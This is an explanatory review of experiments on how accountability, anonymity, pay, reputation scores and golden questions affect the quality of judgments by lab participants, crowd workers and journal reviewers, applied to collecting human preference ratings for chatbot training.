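Telling people that their answers will be checked can make them more honest where anonymity does not, but only if the answers are verifiable. People often claim to have voted when they have not. In a nationally representative survey, Hanmer, Banks and White told some respondents that they would compare the answers with public voting records. This reduced false claims and made the answers more accurate. No public record shows which chatbot response a rater really preferred, so a developer can give this warning only about facts, such as whether the rater holds the nursing licence they mentioned or opened the linked source.

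How much anonymity increases candour depends on the task. Few people would be embarrassed to prefer one explanation of photosynthesis to another, so anonymity would add little candour there and may make raters less careful. Raters comparing ethnic jokes, sexual stories or answers about abortion have more reason to hide their preferences, so anonymity is more likely to make them candid.

### Rating other people

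Experiments on performance appraisal more closely resemble preference rating, since participants judge someone else's work. They also show how much participants' ratings depend on who will hear the justification.

In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) had 247 undergraduates play a manager in two sessions within two weeks. The students worked through a simulated in-tray of paperwork, then watched a videotaped simulation and rated the performance in it. They all watched the same tape, so the researchers could judge the ratings against a common standard. Students who had to justify their ratings in writing were more accurate.

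Antonioni (1994), in *The effects of feedback accountability on upward appraisal ratings*, studied employees who rated their own managers. Employees who signed their ratings scored their managers higher than those who rated anonymously. Managers viewed the process more favorably when they knew who had given which feedback. There was no agreed correct score for each manager, so the higher ratings do not prove that the named employees were less honest. Flattery is the more likely explanation, because the named employees had to go on working for the managers they rated, but the anonymous employees might have been settling grudges.

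Experiments with fictitious subordinates support this reading, because the researchers control how good the work is. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students rated a subordinate whose clerical work was either very good or moderately poor. Students rated the poor work more leniently if they expected to give the subordinate feedback or had seen the subordinate's self-rating, and ratings were highest when both were true. An earlier experiment with 261 undergraduates, *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002), likewise found that a subordinate's self-appraisal influenced ratings of poor performers but not of good ones. The distortion appears when the work is poor and honesty conflicts with kindness.

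Mero and Motowidlo's students justified their ratings to someone other than the person on the tape, while Antonioni's employees and the lenient business students had to answer to the person they were judging. That difference probably explains most of why the first group rated more accurately and the other two gave higher scores. Signed peer review resembles the situation of the employees and business students, while preference rating is closer to Mero and Motowidlo's experiment, because a language model will never ask the rater for an explanation.

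### Judging the method or the result

Psychologists distinguish between process accountability and outcome accountability. A supervisor who asks raters to explain how they compared two responses is holding them accountable for the process they used to reach a judgment. A bonus for golden questions holds them accountable for the outcome, which is whether the judgment turned out right.

Most of the laboratory evidence favours process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly, give better-calibrated probabilities and stop putting more money into failing investments. One proposed reason is that answering for results is more stressful, because people may be punished for bad luck even if they can defend their methods. Another is that telling people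 to be accurate doesn't show them how.

There are exceptions, and one is relevant to ranking several responses. People who had to justify their procedure were more prone to the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better option more attractive. Suppose a rater is torn between a concise response A and a thorough response B. Adding C, a slightly worse version of A, gives no information about B, but the rater can now easily justify choosing A by pointing out that it is clearly better than C. A developer who wants written reasons might therefore do better to show two responses at a time.

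The effect of accountability also depends on the type of task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when people could judge each feature separately and add up the results. The advantage disappeared when the features interacted. Rating chatbot responses can involve either type of task. A rater can check required facts one by one and count them, but can't score a joke in a condolence letter separately, because it makes the rest of the letter worse.

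Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, followed this up with a demanding test. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of their spots. Each feature had a value from 0 to 5, and toxicity followed the formula

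$$y = \frac{4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4 + 2x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3x_4}{8.5}$$

The last two terms make the features interact. A bug with a value of 2 on every feature scores about 5, and one with a value of 4 on every feature scores about 27. Participants estimated the same 25 bugs ten times each, in random order, and learned the right answer after every estimate. One group also had to explain their estimate after 20 of the 250 trials, chosen at random, clearly enough for a stranger to reproduce it. The researchers expected this to push people towards adding up features, which would make them worse at this task.

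It did neither, and the data on accuracy during training were about 5.5 times as likely if justification had no effect as if it had one. Justification also made no difference in a second experiment, which used a task where features simply added up and justification should have helped. The only change was that people felt less confident on the trials they had to explain.

Money most likely explains the difference from Mero and Motowidlo's result. All the participants in Hoffmann and colleagues' first experiment earned points for accuracy on every trial, which they could exchange for cash, and saw how far off they had been. They already had a reason to try and a way to improve, so asking them to justify their answers could add little. If that is right, written justifications would help most on preference pairs with no correct answer, where a developer can't pay raters for accuracy or show them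 their errors.

Patil and colleagues also doubt that the earlier experiments made a fair comparison. In most of them, participants under process accountability did not know which methods the evaluator approved of, while participants under outcome accountability often knew the standard they had to meet. The process groups therefore had the advantage of not knowing their audience's views. They may also have received friendlier treatment, since many expected an interview about their thinking, while some outcome groups were only offered a bonus. Patil and colleagues note that changing a word or two can turn a polite request to explain a decision into a demand. A company with a 50-page rating manual would be holding raters accountable for using a known method, so they would probably follow the manual even where it is wrong.

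*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) describes a much longer experiment, a ten-month forecasting tournament in which more than a thousand people predicted real events. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their reasoning (process accountability), for their accuracy (outcome accountability), for both or for neither. All the accountable groups did better than the unaccountable one. Forecasters who answered for accuracy beat those who answered for process, and their lead grew over time, although process accountability made people better at sharing useful knowledge. Unlike forecasters, who eventually find out what happened, preference raters comparing an ordinary pair of responses have no later event to check their judgment against. For them, "outcome" usually means agreement with a reviewer or with other raters, which brings back the problem of the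 known audience.

### From students to paid raters

Aleksovska and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability has many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave, but warned that the findings do not always carry over to public administration. The same caution applies to preference rating, in part because of the experiments' sample sizes.

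Suppose accountability improves accuracy by 0.3 standard deviations, and a researcher tests this on two groups of 50 students. The difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.2, so it must reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant. The experiment will detect the effect only about a third of the time, and those significant results will overstate it by at least 30%. If journals prefer significant results, the published literature will exaggerate the effect. Large replication projects suggest that roughly half of positive findings in the social and behavioural sciences are confirmed when other researchers repeat the studies. Few recent studies have repeated the experiments on accountability. The closest is *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which found partial support for a well-known 1976 result on personal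 responsibility and the tendency to persist with a failing decision.

Accountability affects professionals as well as students. *Accountability and the quality of regulatory judgment processes* (2022) gave professional regulators a task with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability helped them recall it better and kept them from giving too much weight to whatever they read last. The professionals were significantly more accurate than a comparison group of students, so the choice of rater matters as well as the rules the rater works under.

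Small experiments with random assignment are good at showing that a mechanism exists, such as conformity to a known audience, but much worse at showing how large its effect will be in another job. Leniency towards the person being judged is the effect least likely to carry over to preference rating, where raters judge only a machine. Raters probably do conform to the views of whoever pays them, and this effect could be stronger than in the laboratory, where a student who annoys the experimenter has little to lose. The effect of accountability on care is harder to predict. A participant who expects to explain one judgment may prepare for it thoroughly, but a rater with 300 pairs to finish before a deadline has less time to imagine objections and may find a sentence that reviewers accept and paste it into every box.

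## Experiments on pay and reputation with crowd workers

Most experiments on crowd work took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace where "requesters" offer a fixed price for each small task and approve or reject the work. A rejection leaves the worker unpaid for the task and lowers their approval rating, the share of their past tasks that requesters approved. The rating works as a reputation score because requesters can restrict tasks to workers above a chosen rating.

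### More pay, more work

In 2009 Mason and Watts reported two MTurk experiments in which they varied the pay. Workers on higher pay did more tasks but did not do them any better. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, in which workers used the pay offered to judge what their work was worth, so those who earned more also thought they deserved more and were no more motivated. But a quota, which pays only for a finished batch, produced better work for less money than an equivalent rate per item.

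Most other studies also found that the pay rate had little effect on quality, according to *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021). In one of them, Buhrmester and colleagues offered 2, 10 or 50 cents for a five-minute task. Recruitment took longer at the lower rates, but the data were about equally good.

Very high pay may even do harm. One MTurk worker surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) said it makes people rush to finish as many tasks as they can before others use up the batch. Similar behaviour might explain why performance did not rise steadily with pay when Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues gave MTurk workers an IQ questionnaire. It might also explain why higher pay sometimes made labels less accurate in an experiment on disaster information described by Nesta, a British innovation foundation.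 A data vendor could remove this reason to rush by assigning each rater a fixed set of pairs.

### When a bonus improves the work

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found a task on which money did improve quality. They asked 1,000 MTurk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone could earn a base payment of 50 cents. A random third also got $1 whatever they did, and another third could earn an extra $1 by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found.

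Under MTurk's usual conditions, workers offered a conditional bonus and workers given an unconditional one both found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no extra payment. The conditional bonus was cheaper because only about 47% of workers earned it. It cost the researchers about 36 cents per additional mistake found, compared with 77 cents for the unconditional bonus.

It seems odd that an unconditional dollar worked at all. Gratitude for a pleasant surprise is one possible reason, but in a second experiment it made no clear difference whether workers learned of the extra money before or after accepting the task. Ho and colleagues think that workers were afraid of rejection. When they guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found a single mistake, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. The threat of rejection was therefore worth about as much as a $1 bonus. Their model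 of the worker's choice adds this fear to the standard theory of bonuses:

$$U(q) = p\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q) - c(q)$$

Here q is the quality of the work, p the base payment, b the bonus and c(q) the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Suppose a worker thinks extra care would raise the chance of approval from 80% to 95%. That raises the expected payment by 7.5 cents on a 50-cent task and by 22.5 cents on a $1.50 task, so a worker for whom the extra effort costs 15 cents will make it only for the higher pay. If the task is easy, or the instructions make clear what requesters will accept, the worker has less to guess about and higher pay changes little. Ho and colleagues believe this is why earlier experiments found no effect.

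They also varied the target and the size of the bonus. Workers improved by about the same amount whether they had to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found, but a target of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some gave up. In the comparison most relevant to golden questions, some workers had to find five mistakes, while others had to find 25% of the mistakes that other workers found, which came to five at most. The second group found 1.9 more mistakes. They didn't know how many mistakes there were, so they couldn't aim just above the target, which is what the theory of bonuses predicts informed raters will do.

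A bonus of 5 cents on base pay of 50 cents did little or nothing, and larger bonuses had diminishing returns. This may explain why *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, a 2013 paper by Yin and colleagues, found that the size of a bonus made no difference by itself. They offered between 4 and 32 cents on base pay of 1 cent, so even their smallest bonus was large relative to base pay, and every group was offered a bonus. Workers also have to trust that they will get the bonus. In the 2023 survey, workers said that bonuses made them try harder, but their main worry was whether the requester would pay.

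Several of the proofreading results only just reach statistical significance, and with one-sided tests, so the exact sizes deserve little trust. The direction is more secure, since the conditional bonus also helped in the second experiment, on a different task. It did not help everywhere, though:

| Task | Workers | Gain in quality with each extra minute | Effect of a possible $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
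| Finding spelling mistakes | 1,000 | 0.42 more mistakes found | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Spotting differences between images | 800 invited | 0.17 more correct answers | Better than every other payment scheme |
| Reading handwriting | 220 | None detected | No clear effect; accuracy was about 95% without it |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | 400 | None detected | None detected; accuracy was about 75% without it |

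Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work if a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that people can do it better by trying harder. Trying harder helps little when, for example, a worker replays a clip but can't make out the accent. They recommend a small pilot at fixed pay to see whether workers who take longer produce better work. This is only a rough guide, because slower workers may simply be more conscientious.

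Preference rating probably includes both types of task. Comparing two long answers for factual errors resembles proofreading, so a bonus should help. Deciding which of two jokes is funnier may take a few seconds, and another five minutes might not improve the decision. The suggested pilot is also harder to run on preference pairs, because the developer needs some measure of quality to compare with the time spent.

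### Paying workers to agree

One available measure is agreement with other workers. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 social, financial and mixed incentive schemes on MTurk. Ho and colleagues note that most made little difference to quality, possibly because the performance bonuses were only 3 cents on a base of 30 cents. Workers did best when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers.

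This is encouraging for questions with a right answer, because a worker's best guess about what others will say is usually that answer. It is less encouraging for preferences, because a rater who expects to be in the minority earns more by voting with the majority. A rater trying to impress a supervisor has a similar incentive.

*Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016) tested different descriptions of a bonus on a more subjective task, labelling emotions. The description made no detectable difference on easy items. On difficult ones, workers who got only an appeal to their honesty agreed with other workers less than those under several of the other schemes did. They may have been less careful, but honest people might also differ on difficult emotional material, so the lower agreement is weak evidence that the appeal failed.

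### Does money drive out interest in the work?

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, argue that relying on money lowers the quality of data in the long run. Their main evidence is a 1973 experiment by Lepper and colleagues with preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Some expected a reward for drawing, some got one as a surprise and some got none. After the rewards stopped, the children who had expected one spent less of their free time drawing than the others. The drawings they had made for the reward were also slightly worse.

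Psychologists have two explanations for why rewards can make people lose interest in a task. People may infer their motives from their own behaviour, so a child who draws for a prize concludes that they drew to get the prize. Or a reward may feel like control, which makes the task feel like an obligation. Santy and colleagues think the same thing happens repeatedly on data platforms. As workers lose interest, platforms add more rewards and tighter control, workers concentrate on speed, and quality falls further. Splitting work into tiny repetitive tasks adds to the problem. They point to Wikipedia and Reddit as places where unpaid people produce good material, and suggest collecting data through games that people already want to play.

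The short experiments on MTurk offer little support for the idea that payment damages motivation. If it did, a very small bonus should produce the worst work, because it would reduce motivation without offering enough money to make up for the loss. Gneezy and Rustichini found this pattern among students answering IQ questions, who did worse with a very small bonus than with none. In the proofreading experiment, the 5-cent bonus had little effect, and the $1 bonus improved the work. Santy and colleagues list Mason and Watts among the sources for the common belief that higher pay brings better work, but Mason and Watts found neither an improvement nor a decline in quality.

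In Yin and colleagues' experiments, workers did two similar tasks in a row, and their effort and quality fell when the second bonus was smaller than the first and rose when it was larger. Anchoring on the first bonus explains both changes. The fall alone would seem to support Santy and colleagues, because it resembles the children's loss of interest when the rewards stopped, but crowding out doesn't explain the rise.

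Crowd workers may have had little interest in the tasks to begin with. In the 2023 survey, 64.5% said they set their minimum pay to match what they could earn elsewhere. But the purpose of the work still seemed to matter to some workers. In another MTurk experiment, 80.6% labelled at least one image when they had a meaningful reason for the task, compared with 76.2% when they had no context and 72.3% when they heard that their labels would be thrown away. This shows that a sense of purpose got more people to start, but not that it made them more careful.

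Comparisons between volunteers and paid workers are harder to interpret. In a project labelling images of wetland loss in Louisiana, volunteers produced better labels than MTurk workers, though each MTurk worker rated more images on average. The volunteers had chosen a cause they cared about, so no longer paying the MTurk workers would not necessarily improve their labels.

The experiments cannot rule out harm from pay that builds up slowly. Ho and colleagues' tasks took 8.8 minutes on average, while the cycle that Santy and colleagues describe would take months or years. The risk that pay will crowd out people's own interest in the work seems greater for a project that begins with enthusiasts and later starts paying them per item than for one that hires people who came for the money.

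### What an approval rating reveals

Requesters can use approval ratings to identify careful workers. Psychologists gave a personality survey to 694 American MTurk workers, 458 with ratings above 95% and 236 with lower ones. Most of the surveys contained three attention checks, including a question about whether the worker had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. Among the low-rated workers, 16.4% said they had, compared with 0.4% of the high-rated. A third of the low-rated workers failed at least one check, compared with 2.6% of the high-rated. The low-rated workers also answered related questions less consistently. Attention checks did not detectably improve the data from high-rated workers. Kosinski and colleagues likewise found that groups of high-reputation workers did better on the IQ questionnaire.

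The researchers could not assign ratings at random, so these results show that careful workers tend to have good ratings, but not whether ratings make workers more careful. A good rating also did not guarantee honesty. In a second experiment, all 537 workers had high ratings, and half had completed no more than 100 tasks. About 43% of that half said they had completed more. Some may have forgotten how many they had completed, but workers who know that requesters value experience have a reason to exaggerate.

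The psychologists had planned to include low-rated workers again, but after ten days they had found only 30, even though they raised the pay from 70 cents to $1. Bad workers may have left the platform because of their ratings, or requesters may have approved nearly all work, so that bad workers had high ratings too.

Matherly (2019), in *A panel for lemons?*, found evidence for the second explanation in five studies with 1,875 MTurk workers. Requesters rated workers so positively that the ratings barely distinguished them, except at the very top. Matherly recommends a cutoff of 99% instead of 95%. The tasks were largely subjective, which makes them more like preference rating, but Matherly acknowledges that they may also be less sensitive to differences in quality.

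Lenient approval makes ratings less useful for telling careful workers from careless ones. Suppose 2% of a careful worker's tasks and 30% of a careless worker's are bad. If requesters reject half of all bad work, the two workers will have ratings of about 99% and 85%, and a 95% cutoff will exclude only the careless worker. If requesters reject only one bad task in ten, the ratings will be 99.8% and 97%, and both workers will pass.

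In this example, a 99% cutoff helps only if the worker's record is long enough. After 100 tasks, the careless worker has about a 19% chance of having at most one rejection and therefore passing. After 1,000 tasks, the chance is close to zero. The rating also gives easy and hard tasks equal weight, and it does not record why a requester rejected the work. A vendor that rates its raters by acceptance rate would have the same problems.

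### Why ratings drift upwards

Raters can become more lenient over time. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studied a large online market for freelance work, where the share of workers receiving five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. For ten months, the platform also asked employers for private feedback that neither the worker nor future employers would see. The private scores fell while the public scores for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four or five stars in public.

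Filippas and colleagues also compared the star ratings with the wording of the written reviews. The wording became somewhat warmer over the years, but not nearly enough to explain the higher ratings. The researchers attribute more than half of the rise to falling standards. The 2022 version of their paper shows ratings rising in five online marketplaces.

Their explanation is that a bad score costs the worker future jobs, and employers dislike causing that or dealing with the complaints. How much a score hurts a worker depends on the scores other workers get. Four stars is respectable when the average is four, but looks bad when nearly everyone has five. A mildly disappointed employer therefore gives five, which raises the average and makes four stars look even worse.

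The platform later began showing the private scores to employers in batches, so a worker usually couldn't tell who had given which score. Despite this anonymity, the scores started to rise immediately, while the tone of the written reviews hardly changed. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, but their scores could now hurt the worker. Reviewers at a data vendor may also be reluctant to give low scores if those scores decide whether a rater keeps the job, even if the rater never learns who the reviewer was. A score that software computes from golden questions avoids this pressure.

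Gaikwad and colleagues (2016) designed a reputation system, Boomerang, so that undeserved praise would hurt the person who gives it. Workers whom a requester rates highly get early access to that requester's next tasks, so a requester who gives a careless worker top marks is likely to get more careless work. Similarly, tasks from requesters whom a worker rates highly appear at the top of that worker's list. In field experiments, requesters and workers both gave ratings closer to their private opinions. The method depends on people dealing with each other again, so it would suit a vendor whose reviewers work with a stable team and have to use the data that team produces, but it would do little for a reviewer who scores strangers and never sees their work again.

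### Golden questions in practice

Liu and colleagues tested golden questions on preference data with 90 people from Prolific. Each rater chose the safer response in each of nine pairs, two of which were checks. For 45 raters, the checks were ordinary-looking pairs for which a reward model predicted the answer with near certainty. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both checks right.

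| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy, raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking questions are better at identifying good raters, which is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. With 45 raters per group and seven answers each, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of roughly 5 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 4.1.

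The checks may also measure different things. A rater who ignores an explicit instruction probably didn't read it, but one who picks the wrong response on an ordinary-looking pair may have read it carefully and misunderstood what counts as safe. That rater would make similar mistakes on the other pairs, so the larger gap could reflect skill as much as care. Both groups also had checks and a bonus, so the results cannot show whether golden questions made anyone more careful. With only two questions, someone choosing at random passes both a quarter of the time.

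Workers can learn to recognise golden questions, even ones that look ordinary. Liu and colleagues cite Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), who described how a group of workers could identify them by comparing notes. Golden questions take effort to make, so requesters reuse them, and workers can spot the repeats. Suppose each worker sees 95 pairs from a pool of 10,000 ordinary ones and five from a pool of 20 golden ones. If ten workers flag every pair that at least three of them saw, on average they will find nine or ten of the 20 golden questions and wrongly flag about one ordinary pair. They can then answer the flagged pairs carefully and rush through the rest.

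This becomes much harder if the company uses a larger pool of golden questions and replaces it often. A reward model can help by selecting hundreds of candidate questions at low cost, so that human experts need to check only those.

### Workers who hand the task to a chatbot

Golden questions will rarely catch a worker who uses a language model to answer them. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of MTurk workers used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. They inferred this from workers' keystrokes and from a program trained to recognise machine-written text. In a second study that year, they estimated that about 30% of workers used one on a summarising task. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that share.

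Those estimates are now dated, and they came from writing tasks, where using a chatbot saves a worker a lot of effort. Choosing between two responses takes one click, so a chatbot saves less effort there unless the responses are long. But a click leaves no text for a detector to examine, so a chatbot's vote looks the same as a person's.

The second study also found that summaries became more alike when workers used language models. Such uniformity in preference data would be worse than random clicking, because raters who all submit the same chatbot's choices can reverse a ranking just as dishonest raters can. The company would mistake the result for broad human agreement.

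Santy and colleagues would rather make the work engaging enough that people don't want a shortcut than aggressively police AI use. They also note that AI help can be harmless when the worker stays involved, as in correcting grammar. In preference rating, using a chatbot to look up a fact is quite different from letting it choose the response. Identity checks make it harder for banned workers to return, but they don't show how a worker used a chatbot, because someone whose identity has been verified can still paste both responses into one.

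## Randomised trials in journal peer review

Unlike crowd workers, who usually have no professional standing at stake, journal reviewers judge the work of colleagues in fields where people know their names. Several journals have run trials that varied who learned a reviewer's name, what the reviewer earned or what the journal made public. Normally the editor knows who the reviewers are and the authors do not. The trials therefore show what happens when more people can identify a reviewer, but none included reviewers whom nobody could identify.

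### Signing a review

*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial at the BMJ, a British general medical journal. In 1998 the journal sent 125 consecutive papers to two reviewers each, and the researchers randomly picked one reviewer of each paper to be named to its authors. Two editors, who did not know which reviewer that was, scored each review from 1 to 5 on seven points: how well it dealt with the study's importance, originality, methods, presentation and interpretation, and whether its comments were constructive and backed up. The researchers decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.4 in the average score would not matter to an editor.

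Named reviewers' reviews scored 3.09 for quality and anonymous reviewers' scored 3.06, and both groups spent about the same time reviewing. But 35% of the people asked to sign their reviews declined to review, compared with 23% of those promised anonymity. This difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499).

Two other journals ran similar trials. The journal of the Danish Medical Association gave each of 182 papers one named and one anonymous reviewer, and found no significant difference in quality (p = 0.51). In a trial the British Journal of Psychiatry published in 2000, signed reviews scored higher for quality (p = 0.02) and were more courteous.

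The BMJ later made signing routine, so its next trial tested the effect of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be made public. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) covered 471 papers. For about half of them, chosen at random, the reviewer was told that the signed review might appear on the journal's website. For the rest, the reviewer's name and comments went only to the paper's authors.

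| Trial | Who could learn the reviewer's name | Reviews | Quality score | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ, 1999 | Authors v nobody outside the journal | 226 | 3.09 v 3.06 | Similar |
| British Journal of Psychiatry, 2000 | Authors v nobody outside the journal | 358 | 3.35 v 3.14 | 123 v 99 minutes |
| Danish Medical Association | Authors v nobody outside the journal | 364 | 3.34 v 3.28 | Not reported |
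| BMJ, 2010 | Possibly anyone v authors only | 471 | 3.40 v 3.36 | 182 v 157 minutes |

Across the three trials that revealed reviewers' names to authors, the average gain in review quality was about 0.09 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 0.18), with more precise trials given more weight. Signing may therefore improve reviews a little, but even the top of that range is less than half the gain the BMJ considered worthwhile.

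The quality score covers content and tone, so a review full of mistaken objections can still rate highly. Van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge this but also describe an earlier trial that measured accuracy. In it, 221 reviewers commented on the same paper, and those identified to the authors were no better at detecting its errors than those who stayed anonymous.

Reviewers in the psychiatric trial and the 2010 BMJ trial spent about 25 minutes longer when more people would know who they were. They may have spent some of that time choosing their words carefully. There is one hint that the extra time also improved the reviews. Among papers that the BMJ eventually accepted, the only ones whose reviews would go online, van Rooyen and colleagues found that editors scored reviewers who had been warned of this 0.29 points higher. However, reviewers could not know which papers would be accepted,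 and on the papers they themselves recommended accepting, the difference was only 0.10 and could be chance. With this many comparisons, one positive result is not surprising.

### Who stays when reviewers have to sign

Signing may have changed how people reviewed even though the quality scores were equal, because the signed and anonymous groups may have contained different people. Out of every 100 people the BMJ invited in 1998, about 77 would review anonymously and 65 would sign. If everyone willing to sign would also have reviewed anonymously, then 12 of the 77, or 16%, would have declined if asked to sign. If those 12 were unusually careful reviewers, the signed group lost some of its best people, and signing must have improved the others' reviews for the scores to come out equal. Signing must have made the others' reviews slightly worse if the 12 were unusually careless.

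The British Journal of Psychiatry asked 322 reviewers whether they would let authors know their names. For the 245 who agreed, it randomised whether each review was signed or anonymous. It also scored 57 reviews, all anonymous, by people who had refused. These averaged 2.78, compared with 3.14 for anonymous reviews by people who were willing to sign. Part of that gap may exist because the willing reviewers knew they were in a trial, but it suggests that the reviewers the journal would lose by requiring signatures are weaker, on average, than those it would keep.

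If the BMJ's lost reviewers were also weaker by 0.36 points, their absence would have raised the signed group's average by about 0.06. The observed difference was 0.03, so signing itself would have changed the average by about −0.03, which is close to zero.

On this evidence, requiring signatures mainly makes it harder for a journal to recruit reviewers. To get 100 reviews, the BMJ would have to send about 154 invitations if it required signatures and 130 if it did not. In the 2010 trial, 55% of the 1,039 people invited declined, but that figure does not measure the effect of publication, because people answered before they learned whether their own review might go online. Acceptance was practically the same in both groups (46% and 45%). The most common reason for declining was being too busy, and nobody withdrew after learning whether their review might be published. Van Rooyen and colleagues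 suggest that people who agreed to take part may already have been the more careful reviewers, in which case a warning about publication could do little to improve their reviews.

In preference data, a smaller pool of raters could skew the results in a way that quality scores would not reveal. Suppose 40% of raters prefer blunt answers, and 30% of them refuse to have their names published, compared with 10% of everyone else. The share who prefer blunt answers falls to 34%, even if every remaining rater is careful and honest. An editor can tolerate this kind of loss if the main question is whether a paper is sound, but a developer who wants to know what the public likes can't, because people with unpopular tastes may have the most reason to stay away.

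### Milder verdicts

Signing changed some reviewers' recommendations more than it changed the quality of their reviews. At the psychiatric journal, 18% of signed reviews recommended rejection, compared with 33% of unsigned ones. Named Danish reviewers wanted to reject 2.5% of papers outright, compared with 15% for anonymous ones, although the two groups' average recommendations did not differ significantly. At the BMJ in 1998, anonymous reviewers recommended rejection about 8 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

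This looks like the leniency that laboratory participants showed when the person they were judging would hear from them. The size of the field probably matters too, because general medicine has so many potential reviewers that a reviewer may never deal with the authors again, while Danish doctors belong to a much smaller community. Of the anonymous Danish reviewers, 65% had an idea who wrote the paper, and 84% of those guessed correctly.

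Retaliation seems to have been rare at the BMJ. The journal gave authors and reviewers a card for confidentially reporting any harm caused by open review, and van Rooyen and colleagues say the journal received one report in nearly five years. But those reviewers had accepted the risk, unlike the conference reviewers whose names leaked in 2025.

No trial had a correct verdict to compare the reviews with, so the reviewers who signed may have been too kind or the anonymous ones too harsh. The closest parallel in preference rating is probably a rater who checks another rater's work.

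### Hiding reviewers from one another

Reviewers may also defer to each other. At many computer science conferences, a paper's reviewers discuss it online before the final decision. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned reviewers and papers at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence to discussions in which reviewers either could or could not see one another's names. In both conditions, the names were hidden from the papers' authors but visible to the meta-reviewer, who oversees the discussion much as an associate editor would.

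The main result is that, among papers with both senior and junior reviewers, the final decision was closest to a senior reviewer's original score on 50% of papers when names were visible and on 40% when they were hidden (p = 0.04). Rastogi and colleagues call this undue influence, but that description is fair only if senior reviewers judge no better than junior ones, which the trial did not measure. Still, the reviewers could read each other's arguments in both conditions, so senior reviewers' extra influence presumably came from the visible names.

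Hiding names was supposed to encourage junior reviewers to speak up, but they posted about equally often either way. It was the senior reviewers who posted more when nobody could see who they were, 0.49 times per paper instead of 0.40. Politeness did not differ, perhaps because the meta-reviewer was always watching. (The researchers measured it with a language model whose scores for the same post were only moderately consistent.)

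In a survey, 12 of 167 respondents said they had experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see one another's names, nearly all of them at other venues. Some described reviewers who gave fellow reviewers' names to a paper's authors, after which someone pressed for a favourable review.

An earlier BMJ trial, which van Rooyen and colleagues summarise, found that reviewers wrote slightly better reviews when a fellow reviewer would learn their name, but the difference was again too small to matter to an editor. This is consistent with the conference result, because reviewers may take more care over their own reports when a colleague will know who wrote them, and the colleague's reputation may then distort the discussion. Some of the conference's reviewers suggested revealing names only after the discussion had ended. A developer whose raters discuss disputed pairs could do the same,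 or show the names only to a supervisor.

### Paying reviewers and publishing their speed

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014, *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*) tested the effects of money and publicity by randomly dividing 1,500 reviewers for the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. The first kept the usual 45-day deadline, and the second had 28 days. The third also had 28 days and was offered a $100 gift card for meeting the deadline. The fourth kept the 45-day deadline but was told that the journal would publish each reviewer's turnaround time by name. Authors still could not tell who had reviewed their paper.

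| Group | Accepted the invitation | Median time to review |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 67.6% | 48 days |
| 28 days | 64.1% | About 12 days less than with the 45-day deadline |
| 28 days and $100 | 72.0% | A further 8 days less |
| 45 days and published times | 61.1% | About 2 days less than with the 45-day deadline, after adjusting for who accepted |

The deadline cost nothing and saved more time than the money did, although missing it had no direct consequence. The money mattered most in the week before the deadline, when referees received a reminder and nearly half of the paid group submitted their reviews. In all, 66% of the paid group finished within 28 days, compared with 36% of the unpaid group with the same deadline. Chetty and colleagues also checked whether the gift card had attracted faster referees. Even if those who agreed to review only because of the gift card were the quickest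 in the group, about 61% of the others still met the deadline.

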